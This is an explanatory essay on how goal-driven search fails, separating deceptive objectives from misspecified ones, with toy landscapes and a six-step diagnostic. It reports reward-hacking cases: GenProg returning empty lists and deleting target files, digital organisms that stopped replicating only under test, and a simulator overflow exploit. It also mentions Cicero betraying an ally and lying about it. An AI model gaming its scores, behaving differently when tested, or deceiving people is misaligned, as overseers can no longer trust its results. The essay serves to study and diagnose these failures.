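# Deceptive and misspecified objectives: two ways a goal-driven search fails

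## Search, scores and what the designer wants

Many problems in engineering and science are search problems. A designer wants a controller for a robot, a strategy for a game or a program that solves a mathematical problem, and there are too many candidates to examine one by one. An algorithm therefore proposes some candidates, scores each one, and uses the scores to choose which to try next.

A search of this kind can fail in two ways. The score is a *deceptive objective* if the designer wants the candidate with the best possible score, but rising scores lead the algorithm away from it. For example, a search that scores maze-running robots by how near they stop to the goal can settle on robots that drive into a dead end beside the goal. The score is a *misspecified objective* if the designer does not want the candidate with the best possible score. For example, a robot arm scored on the height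 of a red block's underside can flip the block over when the designer wanted it stacked on a blue one.

A deceptive objective is a score that gives poor guidance about where the better solutions are. Researchers also use the word "deceptive" for AI systems that deceive people, which is a separate subject. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, reports a case of that other kind, in which Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, betrayed an ally and then falsely claimed to have missed the ally's messages.

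### How a search works

The genetic algorithm, which dates back to John Holland's work in 1975, is a convenient example because its steps are simple. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) describes a basic form in which each candidate is a string of zeros and ones. The algorithm starts with a population of random strings and computes a number for each, called its *fitness*. It makes several copies of the fitter strings and discards the less fit. It then makes small random changes by flipping single bits (mutation) and exchanging stretches of bits between two parents (crossover). This produces a new generation, and the cycle repeats. In many practical uses no formula for fitness exists, so the algorithm measures a candidate's fitness by running it on the task.

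Hillclimbing is simpler still. The algorithm picks a random string, scores every string that differs from it by one bit, moves to the best of these if it is an improvement, and repeats until no single flip helps. Forrest and Mitchell used a version that then restarts from another random string and returns the highest-scoring string from all the climbs.

Some systems today run the same loop with a language model in place of random bit flips. In the arrangement that *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes, an outer loop keeps a population of programs, the language model mutates or recombines selected parents, an automated evaluator scores the offspring, and the fittest become the next parents. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, worked this way on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. It produced the largest improvement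 in the known lower bound in twenty years. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models of the time had no advanced knowledge of the problem, and he attributed the creativity of the results to "hill climbing in the code space".

Reinforcement learning usually involves a single agent, which acts in an environment and receives a numerical *reward* as it goes. A learning rule adjusts the agent's policy, its way of acting, to raise the total reward over time. A household robot might receive positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Lehman (2019) notes in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that evolutionary methods give one fitness value to an individual's whole trial, whereas traditional reinforcement learning supplies a reward at every step. Neither failure depends on that difference. In both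 families, the algorithm varies what it already has, usually by a little, and keeps the variations that score better.

### Local and global optima

Searching by small changes keeps the computation manageable, but it is also how a search gets stuck. For example, if a four-bit string's score is its number of ones, except that 0000 scores 5, then 0000 is the *global optimum*, the string with the highest score.

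A hillclimber that starts at 0011 has a score of 2. Turning either zero into a one raises the score to 3, and turning either one into a zero lowers it to 1, so the climber adds ones until it reaches 1111, with a score of 4. It stops there because flipping any one bit lowers the score to 3. The string 1111 is a *local optimum*: no small change improves it, though a better solution exists elsewhere. Eleven of the sixteen possible starting strings lead to 1111, and only the five with at most one 1 lead to 0000.

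Whether a point is a local optimum depends on the available moves as well as the score. An algorithm that could flip all four bits at once would get from 1111 to 0000 in one step. A population also explores more of the search space than a single hill climber, although selection soon narrows it. Forrest and Mitchell call this convergence a two-edged sword because a genetic algorithm finds the fittest region quickly but can also magnify a small sampling error and converge too early on the wrong region.

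Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate the same problem with a Chinese finger trap. A person can't get free by pulling their fingers apart. They must first push them together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate states stepping stones, and argue that scores measuring closeness to a goal do not necessarily reward them.

### Three meanings of "objective"

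A solution can be the global optimum of a score and still be useless. Explaining this clearly requires separating three meanings of the word "objective".

"Objective" can mean the designer's purpose, such as a clean office or a stable plasma. The *intended value* of a solution, written U, is how well the solution serves that purpose. Often nobody has written U down, and the designer may never have thought about parts of it. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on a project that trained a controller for a tokamak fusion reactor, gives an example in an account that Dharna and colleagues reprint. The controller's task was to keep the plasma stable. It did, but it used coils that the engineers had installed for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the team not to do it again. Nobody had thought to forbid it, because no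 human engineer would have used the coils that way. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and trained it again.

"Objective" can also mean the score that stands for the purpose. This *written objective*, J, is the fitness function, reward or test that the algorithm receives. J is whatever number the computer returns, so a bug in the simulator can change it, as can a mistake in the formula. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) therefore count both the reward and the training environment as part of the task specification. J is nearly always a stand-in for the purpose. In Lehman's example, a model learns to predict creditworthiness. Its J is accuracy on past data, while the lender's purpose is to allocate loans efficiently within legal and moral norms. Plain accuracy ignores that some mistakes do more damage than others.

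Whether a gap between J and U is a problem depends on the purpose of the work. A researcher who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms wants to know which algorithm reaches a high J, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that a solution that exploits a loophole is a good sign for this purpose. Such a solution is a defect when someone needs the task done.

The remaining meaning is the use of J to choose the next step. Hillclimbing moves to the neighbour with the higher score, and a genetic algorithm breeds from the fitter strings. A search can have a score without using it this way. *Novelty search* ignores J and selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley, who propose the method, note that one still has to check each individual against the goal criteria to know when to stop. J, or some other test, can therefore still serve as a *success test*,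 the rule for picking a solution or ending the search, even when it no longer guides the search.

The slogan "abandon the objective" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the designer stops using J to steer the search, but may still have a firm purpose and a reliable test for it. It can also mean discarding J entirely, in which case the designer needs another way to recognise a good solution. Very few people who recommend either step propose giving up U.

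### Where the two vocabularies come from

The term "deception" comes from the theory of genetic algorithms. The prevailing view in the 1980s was that a genetic algorithm works by detecting short patterns of bits that do well on average and combining them into longer ones. In a 1980 dissertation, Bethke constructed functions on which this goes wrong because patterns with low average fitness contain the global optimum. The four-bit score above has the same property. The eight strings that begin with 1 average 2.5 and the eight that begin with 0 average 2.125, but the best string begins with 0. The same is true at the other three positions, so an algorithm that follows these averages will prefer a 1 at every position. In 1987, David Goldberg named such functions "deceptive".

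Researchers soon disagreed about how much deception explains. Some thought the field was making too much of it, while Whitley concluded in 1991 that the only challenging problems are those with some degree of deception. Tanese had found that genetic algorithms did badly on a whole family of test functions, including some that theory predicted would be fairly easy. Forrest and Mitchell re-examined these functions in 20 runs of their own with 32-bit strings. Neither the genetic algorithm nor hillclimbing ever found the best string, though on average hillclimbing came within about 5% of the maximum score and the genetic algorithm within about 12%. When they lengthened the strings to 128 bits, which reduced the overlap between the interacting parts of each function, the genetic algorithm found the optimum in 19 of 20 runs. A search can miss the best score for reasons other than deception, and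 the miss alone is not enough to tell which reason applies.

By 2011 Lehman and Stanley were using "deceptive" more broadly, for any problem where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. They acknowledge that this departs from Goldberg's definition. Unlike his, their definition doesn't mention patterns of bits, so it is easy to apply to robots and neural networks. It is also less precise, because it depends on what counts as "reasonable".

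The vocabulary for misspecified objectives is newer than that for deceptive ones, but the problem itself is not. In the 1990s Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk by rewarding forward motion, and he got tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over. Lehman writes that nearly everyone in evolutionary computation has met something similar. Researchers usually fix the fitness function and rerun the search before the experiment takes its final form, so the failed versions seldom appear in print. This may partly explain why the field had so many such anecdotes and so little theory about them.

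The present terms come mostly from AI safety research. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues listed "reward hacking" among five concrete safety problems, and in the same year Amodei and Jack Clark described a boat in a racing game that circled collecting points and never finished the course. Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, gathered examples from both reinforcement learning agents and evolutionary algorithms into one list. She reserved the term *specification gaming* for behaviour that is clearly a hack and left out solutions that are merely suboptimal. Her distinction matches the one between the two failures, since the robot in the dead end is suboptimal and the flipped block is a hack. By 2020 the list had about 60 entries, and Krakovna and colleagues defined specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving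 the intended outcome.

### Why the two failures meet in arguments for open-ended search

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Lehman and Stanley write that it seems natural to blame the search algorithm when a search fails, but that the problem may be pursuing the objective at all. Krakovna and colleagues are thus criticizing J itself, while Lehman and Stanley are criticizing the use of J to guide the search. The second criticism can be justified even when J accurately describes what the designer wants.

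The case for open-ended search, which has no fixed end point and keeps producing new forms, draws on both complaints. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Lehman and Stanley presented novelty search as an answer to deception and tested it on robots in mazes. Their chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the broader claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide the search, so it may sometimes be better to search without one. They made the argument at book length in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015).

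Dharna and colleagues also discuss the other failure. They report that the book argues that for sufficiently challenging tasks objectives are "inherently deceptive and misaligned", and they add their own observation that optimising hard for a stand-in reward often produces degenerate behaviour. From this they suggest that finding better stand-ins may not be the solution. The quoted phrase combines the two vocabularies, as does the paper's author list, which includes both Lehman and Krakovna. Lehman's 2019 chapter had treated a wrong fitness function and a correct objective with many local optima as separate problems.

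If the two failures are the same, one remedy might work for both, and evidence that novelty search escapes dead ends would also be evidence that it protects against gaming. Otherwise, that inference needs its own argument. Two questions therefore need answers. Which of the two failures does novelty search address? And does it help to stop guiding the search by the written objective when nobody wants the solution that scores best on it?

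## How the two failures differ

A search can return only *reachable* solutions, which are those that some sequence of its moves leads to, whatever the scores of the solutions along the way. Each reachable solution has a score J and an intended value U.

A written objective is misspecified if the reachable solution with the highest J has a lower U than some other reachable solution. It is deceptive if the solution with the highest J also has the highest U, but a search that follows rising scores from its starting point stops at a solution with a lower U. Both failures therefore depend on J, U and the set of reachable solutions, but deception also depends on where the search starts and which moves it can make. Designers usually accept a solution that is nearly the best, so both failures come in degrees.

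### The specification gap and the search gap

The *specification gap* is the highest reachable U minus U at J's best solution. It is the value that the designer would lose even if the search worked perfectly. The *search gap* is U at J's best solution minus U at the solution the search found. Together they account for the whole loss:

total shortfall in U = specification gap + search gap

The total shortfall is the highest reachable U minus U at the solution found. It equals the sum of the two gaps because U at J's best solution is subtracted in one gap and added in the other, so it cancels. This equation follows from the definitions alone and is not an empirical result or a theorem from the literature.

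The specification gap is never negative, because no reachable solution can exceed the highest reachable U. The search gap can be negative, because a search that misses J's best solution may find one the designer prefers. This can happen only if J is misspecified, and a negative search gap can at most cancel the specification gap. If several solutions tie for the highest J, the cautious choice is to use the one with the lowest U.

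### Three small landscapes

Suppose nine possible solutions are arranged in a row as states 0 to 8. A hillclimber starts at state 3 and greedily climbs J, moving one step left or right at a time. The three landscapes below differ only in their scores and values.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: J and U | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
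| B: J | 20 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B: U | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| C: J | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| C: U | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In all three landscapes, state 2 scores higher than state 3, and state 4 scores lower than state 3, so the search turns left and climbs to state 0, where it stops. Someone who watched only the path couldn't tell the three searches apart, but their results have different values.

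| Landscape | U at solution found | U at J's best solution | Highest U | Specification gap | Search gap | Total shortfall | U after complete search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Landscape A is deceptive. J and U are identical, so the score measures exactly what the designer wants. State 8 is the best solution, but the search would have to cross states that score 0 to reach it. The maze robot that drives into a dead end beside the goal faces the same problem.

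Landscape B is misspecified. The search succeeds completely at maximizing J, because it ends at state 0, which has the highest J in the row. But state 0 is worthless, like the flipped block. The search gap is therefore zero, and the specification gap accounts for the entire loss.

Landscape C is also misspecified, but the designer still gets the best possible result. J is highest at state 8, which is a worthless exploit, and the low scores in the middle of the row keep the search from reaching it. The designer would probably conclude that the score is sound, since U rose with J at every step from 1 to 10.

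The last column gives the result of a complete search, which examines all nine states and returns the one with the highest J. Complete search fixes the failure in A, raising U from 4 to 10. It doesn't change the result in B, because the climber had already found the state with the highest J. In C, it lowers U from 10 to 0.

A real problem can have both failures. If state 7 in landscape A had a U of 12 while its J stayed at 5, the specification gap would be 2, the search gap 6 and the total shortfall 8. A complete search would recover 6 of the 8. Raising J at state 7 to 12 would recover nothing by itself, because the greedy search would still turn left and stop at state 0. Designers can rarely calculate these gaps for a real problem, because they don't know J's best solution and have no formula for U, so they have to use indirect tests to diagnose the failure.

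### Misleading scores and flat scores

A search can also fail because the scores give it no direction. Suppose J is 10 at state 8 and 0 everywhere else. Greedy climbing from state 3 stops immediately because neither neighbour is an improvement. If the search breaks ties by choosing a neighbour at random, it wanders back and forth and reaches state 8 after 41 steps on average. In landscape A, the same rule makes no difference to a search that starts at state 3, because there is no tie to break and the search goes left every time.

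Landscape A also contains a small flat region around state 5, where the states on both sides score 0. A search that starts there and breaks ties at random is equally likely to end at state 0 or state 8. A search that starts anywhere from state 0 to state 4 always ends at state 0, and one that starts anywhere from state 6 to state 8 always ends at state 8. Whether J misleads a search therefore depends on where the search starts.

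Lehman and Stanley attribute flat regions, which evolutionary researchers call neutral networks, to a deficiency in the objective function, which is ambiguous about which way the search should go. Their broad definition of deception covers this case whenever a reasonable algorithm would take too long. But they also describe a deceptive objective more narrowly, as one that actively points the wrong way, which a flat one doesn't do. The narrower description is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a search in a flat region may only need more steps, while in a misleading region more steps of the same kind lead back to the same local optimum.

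### Goldberg's minimal deceptive problem

Goldberg's original example of deception, the minimal deceptive problem of 1987, has only four strings, 00, 01, 10 and 11. It is deceptive because 11 has the highest score, but strings with a 0 at one of the two positions score better on average than strings with a 1 there.

In this illustration, which is not Goldberg's own, 00 scores 3, 01 scores 2, 10 scores 0 and 11 scores 4. Strings that begin with 0 average 2.5 and those that begin with 1 average 2, although the best string, 11, begins with 1. At the second position, the averages correctly favor 1, since strings that end in 1 average 3 and those that end in 0 average 1.5.

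A one-bit problem cannot be deceptive, because each pattern is a complete string, so the better pattern is also the better string. A two-bit problem can be deceptive at one position but not at both. If 0 scored higher on average than 1 at both positions, adding the two inequalities would imply that 00 scores higher than 11, which contradicts the assumption that 11 is best.

With three bits, the average scores of all the patterns can lead a search away from the best string. Liepins and Vose (1991), in *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, call a function *fully deceptive* if, in every comparison between patterns with at least one open position, the pattern that matches the exact opposite of the best string has the highest average. They give a formula for such functions at any length above two. For three bits, it gives 111 a score of 1 and 000 a score of 5/6, while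 strings with a single 1 score 1/3 and strings with two 1s score 0. Strings that begin with 0 average 3/8, and strings that begin with 1 average 1/3. Among pairs of leading bits, 00 has the highest average, at 7/12, ahead of 11 at 1/2, so an algorithm that judges a string by its parts will move toward 000 even though 111 scores higher.

Deception in this sense concerns averages over patterns, while a local optimum concerns single moves, so the two often occur together but neither implies the other. Suppose the scores of 00 and 01 in the two-bit example are exchanged, so that 00 scores 2 and 01 scores 3. The averages at the first position stay the same, so the function is still deceptive. But a hillclimber that flips one bit at a time now reaches 11 from every starting string, including from 00 by way of 01.

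Wilson (1991), in *GA-Easy Does Not Imply Steepest-Ascent Optimizable*, gives an example of the reverse. His three-bit function gives 111 a score of 3, strings with two 1s a score of 1, strings with a single 1 a score of 0, and 000 a score of 2. Every comparison of averages favours the pattern that contains 111, so the function is not deceptive in Goldberg's sense. But a hillclimber ends at 000 if it starts there or at any string with a single 1, which together make up half of the possible starting strings.

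Deception in Goldberg's sense is also an imperfect guide to how hard a problem is in practice. Forrest and Jones (1995) report that some deceptive problems are easy for a genetic algorithm and some non-deceptive problems are difficult. The definition based on starting points and moves is therefore safer for diagnosing a failed search, because it applies to whichever algorithm is in use.

### Moves and encodings

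Changing the moves can remove deception without changing J. If the search in landscape A can jump up to four states at a time, it can reach state 7 from state 3. State 7 scores 5, more than the 4 at state 0, so the search jumps there and then steps to state 8. The objective is therefore no longer deceptive for this search.

Jones (1995) takes a "one-operator, one-landscape" view of search. A landscape consists of solutions, their scores and a rule for which solutions are neighbours. Each operator, or type of move, has its own rule and therefore its own landscape. A genetic algorithm that uses both mutation and crossover is searching two landscapes, and a solution that is a local optimum in one may not be a local optimum in the other.

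Rewriting the solutions in a different code has a similar effect. Liepins and Vose use a rule to give each solution in their fully deceptive function a new string. In the three-bit case, the solution that was 111 becomes 001, and 000 stays the same, so the two best solutions are now one flip apart instead of three. Every comparison of averages now favours the best solution, which makes the function what they call *fully easy*. A one-bit hillclimber now reaches the best solution from six of the eight starting strings instead of four, and stalls on a tie from the other two. All eight solutions keep their J and U, so the specification gap is unchanged.

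The choice of algorithm matters for the same reason. The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm records how often each position holds a 1 among the better strings, and generates new strings from those frequencies. *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis* (2020) finds that it performs well on DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, a function that divides a string into two-bit blocks and counts the run of perfect blocks at the start, plus the value of the block that follows. *Parameter-less hierarchical BOA* reports that on strings made of fully deceptive three-bit blocks, the same algorithm needs exponentially many evaluations, no better than random search, because all statistics on fewer than three bits lead away from the optimum. An algorithm that treats each group of three bits as a unit avoids the problem.

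No comparable trick works on a misspecified objective. In landscape B, a search with jumps of any length ends at state 0. In landscape C, a search with jumps of up to four states ends at state 0 with a U of 10. With jumps of up to five, it can reach state 8 from the start, so it goes directly to the exploit and U falls to 0.

### Which solutions are reachable

The specification gap changes if the designer alters the set of reachable solutions. If the designer of landscape C makes state 8 impossible, J's best solution becomes state 0, which also has the highest U, and both gaps are zero. The tokamak team did something similar when they removed the controller's access to the coils it had misused.

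In landscape B, the same repair of forbidding state 0 makes state 8 J's best solution. This is the state the designer wants, so the specification gap falls from 10 to 0. But the search still turns left from state 3 and now stops at state 1, where U is 3, leaving a search gap of 7. Blocking the exploit has turned a misspecified objective into a deceptive one, and a designer who looked only at the disappointing result might think the repair had failed.

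### When two rewards rank policies differently

A J that is safe to increase under any circumstances would help a designer who can't inspect every solution, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a J rarely exists in reinforcement learning. The paper compares reward functions by the expected total reward each gives a policy. Let J be that total for the written reward and U the total for the true reward. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies such that J is strictly higher for one and U is strictly higher for the other. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, and no increase in J can reduce U.

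Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the written reward gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the written reward and the owner's values form an unhackable pair. If it gives 1 for the attic alone, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing and is worth 2. Small differences in value can matter too. A written reward of 1 for every room is unhackable when the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together but earns less reward.

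These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The main theorem covers policies that assign probabilities to actions. By this theorem, if a set of policies contains an open region, then any two reward functions that are unhackable on that set either rank all its policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same value. A set contains an open region if it includes some policy and every policy that results from slightly changing its action probabilities. The set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, satisfies this condition. The theorem assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that there is more than one action, that every state is reachable, and that rewards depend only on what happens at the current step.

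The reasoning is simplest if the agent can toss a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. Suppose the best policy has a J and a U of 1, the worst has a J and a U of 0, and another policy has a J of 0.6 and a U of 0.4. A fair coin toss between the best and the worst gives a policy with a J and a U of 0.5. This policy has a lower J but a higher U than the one with a J of 0.6, so J and U are a hackable pair. The only exception is when every policy has the same position between worst and best under J as under U, in which case both give the same ranking of policies. For stationary policies, Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof, which uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state.

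The cleaning robot shows the effect of the extra freedom. The written reward of 1, 1 and 0 was unhackable before. Now one policy cleans only the attic, for a J of 1 and a U of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, for a J of 0.9 and a U of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises J but lowers U, so the pair of rewards is now hackable.

Restricting attention to good policies does not help, because Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds for the set of all policies whose J is within any fixed positive margin of the best. They prove the same for sets of nearly deterministic policies. But if a finite set contains at least two policies that differ in how often they take some action in some state, then every reward function has an unhackable partner that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies identically. A suitable J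 therefore exists for such a set, though the designer may not have written it.

Hackability differs from a specification gap, however. The pair with true values of 1, 1.5 and 3 is hackable, yet cleaning all three rooms has both the highest J and the highest U, so the specification gap is zero. Conversely, the reward that ignores the kitchen is unhackable for the all-or-nothing robot, but a robot that leaves the kitchen dirty can still earn the maximum J while losing a third of the available U. The theorem shows that J and U almost always disagree about some pair of policies, but not that they disagree about the best policy or that a search will find the policies on which they disagree.

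Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a complicated policy with low J and high U as evidence of hackability, even though a search for high J would probably never find it. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". An unhackable J can still be deceptive. In landscape A, J and U are the same function, so no pair of states could be hackable, yet the search still loses 6 of a possible 10.

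### What more search does

More search tends to reduce a search gap, because it gives more chances to find J's best solution. Wilson's experiments show how much search this can take. He joined copies of his three-bit function end to end, so that a hillclimber had to start well in every block to find the best string. For 15-bit strings, about 22 random starts give an even chance that at least one succeeds. For 30-bit strings, it takes about 709 starts and roughly 319,000 evaluations in total. A genetic algorithm with the same population size found the best 30-bit string in all ten runs, using about 21,000 evaluations per run. It could combine good blocks from different strings, whereas each hillclimber had to find all of them by itself.

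Running the same search for longer may also achieve nothing within any feasible amount of computation. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, describe their earlier experiment with Picbreeder, a website on which people evolve images by choosing the ones they like. Users had arrived at a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When Woolley and Stanley made that picture the explicit target, the same evolutionary algorithm failed to reproduce it in 20 automated runs of 30,000 generations each. The target was exactly what they wanted, so the specification gap was zero. Their explanation is that the necessary intermediate images do not resemble a skull, so a score for resemblance penalises them. A complete search would find the picture in principle, but there are too many possible images to search them all.

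With a misspecified objective, a stronger search can make the result worse. Skalse and colleagues cite plots by two other groups in which the true reward first rises with the written reward, then collapses while the written reward keeps rising. One of those groups, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), constructed faulty rewards for several environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues also describe how better optimisation led a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, to cartwheel so successfully that it broke the simulator. Landscape C follows the same pattern, with U rising alongside J until the search becomes powerful enough to find state 8.

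Early success is weak evidence that a score is sound. Skalse and colleagues point out that simple behaviours with low J and high U may appear early in training and lead people to trust the score before further optimisation drives U down. A designer who responds to every disappointing result with more computation assumes that the search gap is the problem.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer who keeps optimising a reward has to limit either the possible policies or the optimisation to prevent hacking. In landscape B, limiting the optimisation could mean stopping one step early, at state 1. The designer would then get a U of 3 instead of 0, but state 8 offers 10. Weak search avoids the exploit in B but doesn't help find the wanted solution.

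## Finding out which failure has occurred

A designer with a disappointing result knows that U is too low but not which of the two gaps caused this. In practice, the designer can find out by getting a good solution some other way and comparing its score with that of the result.

### Six steps

1. Inspect the result and judge its intended value without relying on J.
2. Build or demonstrate a solution that does what the designer wants, using only what the search could have used. This is the reference solution.
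3. Score the reference solution with J, under the same conditions as the result.
4. Compare the two scores.
5. Follow a known route from the search's starting point to the reference solution, and check whether J falls along the way.
6. Give the search more effort, and record J and U separately.

The comparison comes before the extra search because it can warn the designer that more search would do harm.

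| Observation | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution scores higher than the result | The search missed a solution with a higher J | Whether some unwanted solution scores higher still |
| An unwanted result scores higher than the best intended solution | J is misspecified | Whether the search could find the intended solution after a repair |
| An unwanted result scores higher than one intended solution | J ranks these two solutions wrongly | Whether a better intended solution would outscore the result |
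| J falls along a known route to the reference solution | A search that accepts only improvements cannot follow that route | Whether J rises all the way along another route |
| With more search, J rises and U falls | J ranks the newer solutions wrongly | Whether even more search would find a solution with a higher J and a high U |

### Judging the result without its score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. One of them, Peter Krcah, bred creatures to jump. He scored each creature by how high above the ground its initially lowest block rose. Some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times as high as earlier ones, but when Krcah watched them he saw that they were not jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the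 ground, fell head first, and swung the foot into the air.

Watching a system's behavior is not always enough to identify the failure. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to be grasping it. A view from another angle would have shown this. Sometimes the inspector also needs expertise. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. The layouts scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert said nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data would accept them.

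The conditions of the inspection matter too. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so his system measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and removed those that replicated faster than their parents. The test always supplied the same inputs, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. These organisms passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

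A nearly perfect score early in a search is a good reason to examine the solution closely. Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once. The solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed in the simulator's memory, and the simulator recorded a force of zero.

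### Comparing the result with an intended solution

Suppose the result is poor and the reference solution has a higher J. Then the search has failed, because it did not find the solution with the highest J. The objective may also be misspecified, because a better search might find an exploit with an even higher J, as in landscape C.

If the unwanted result has the higher J, the conclusion depends on the quality of the reference. An unwanted result that outscores every intended solution proves that J is misspecified, because J's best solution is then not an intended one. But a designer usually has only one or two intended solutions to compare, and they may be weak. Suppose the unwanted result has a J of 6 and a U of 4, the reference has a J and a U of 5, and a third solution, which the search missed, has a J and a U of 10. If nothing scores higher than the third solution, J's best solution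 is the one the designer wants, even though comparing only the first two makes J look misspecified. Rewriting J would not address the problem, which is that the search missed this solution.

A designer can strengthen a weak reference by starting a new search from it. If J rises and the solutions remain good, the designer has a better reference. If the search moves from a good solution to a bad one with a higher J, the designer has found two solutions that J and U rank in opposite order.

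Lens design provides an unusually strong reference for comparison. Earlier researchers, using a different optimisation method, had identified two families of lens systems as probably the best possible. Lehman and colleagues report that Christian Gagné's team evolved a design that beat both by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A practical design that scored even better could exist, but this is unlikely because specialists had already searched for the best designs.

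If J has a known maximum, the designer may not need a reference at all. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, was given a sorting program to fix. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and an empty list counted as ordered. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list and so passed every test. A correct sorting program could only tie with it, so maximising J did not guarantee a program that sorts.

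Another GenProg experiment shows why the two solutions need fresh copies of the test environment. The score measured how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. A reference solution scored after the deletion would also have received a perfect score, whatever its quality.

### The block-stacking reward

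*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes the robot arm that flipped a block. The researchers trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. They tried several reward functions, with components that included 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1.00 for stacking it. The arm received the grasping reward when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which the researchers assumed could happen only if the arm was holding it. In one failed version, they calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm flipped the brick over to collect the reward.

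The brick visibly isn't stacked, so U is low. A stacked brick is the obvious reference solution, but its score depends on the full reward, of which there are two accounts. Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward for the height of the red brick's underside while the arm is not touching the brick. If the two bricks are equally tall, the underside ends up about one brick's height above the table whether the arm stacks the red brick or flips it. Stacking earns no more reward than flipping and takes longer, so the reward is misspecified.

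Given the reward components that Popov and colleagues list, flipping the brick, a standard example of specification gaming, could have been a search failure. If flipping earned only the 0.25 for a grasp, and the 1.00 for stacking was also in force, then a stacked brick earned four times as much per step as a flipped one. The grasping component would still be faulty, but the total reward would favour stacking, and the flip would be a local optimum. Popov and colleagues do not print the full reward for that run, so both diagnoses remain possible.

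Other attempts in the same project are easier to diagnose. In one, the arm did not stack the brick because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward, so J fell on the way to the intended solution. An arm that only held the brick could earn at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 in an episode, while policies with an average above 100 reliably stacked the brick. The intended solution scored much higher, so this was a search failure.

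The simplest reward gave 1 for a completed stack and 0 for everything else. From the normal starting positions the arm learned nothing, because random movement almost never produced a stack. J was flat along the route rather than misleading. Popov and colleagues then started each training episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task. With the same reward, every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps. The reward was therefore adequate, and the arm had failed earlier because it could not reach the part of the task where the reward could guide learning.

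### The creatures that fell over

In his experiment, Karl Sims scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Some of the tall bodies that fell over also somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each body settle before scoring began, so that a fall no longer counted.

Lehman and colleagues list this case under misspecified fitness functions, and Lehman treats it as a representative case of reward hacking. Neither account gives the score a walking creature would have received under the original measure, which the comparison requires. Lehman and colleagues explain that falling was simpler for the search to discover than walking, but this would be true even if walking scored higher.

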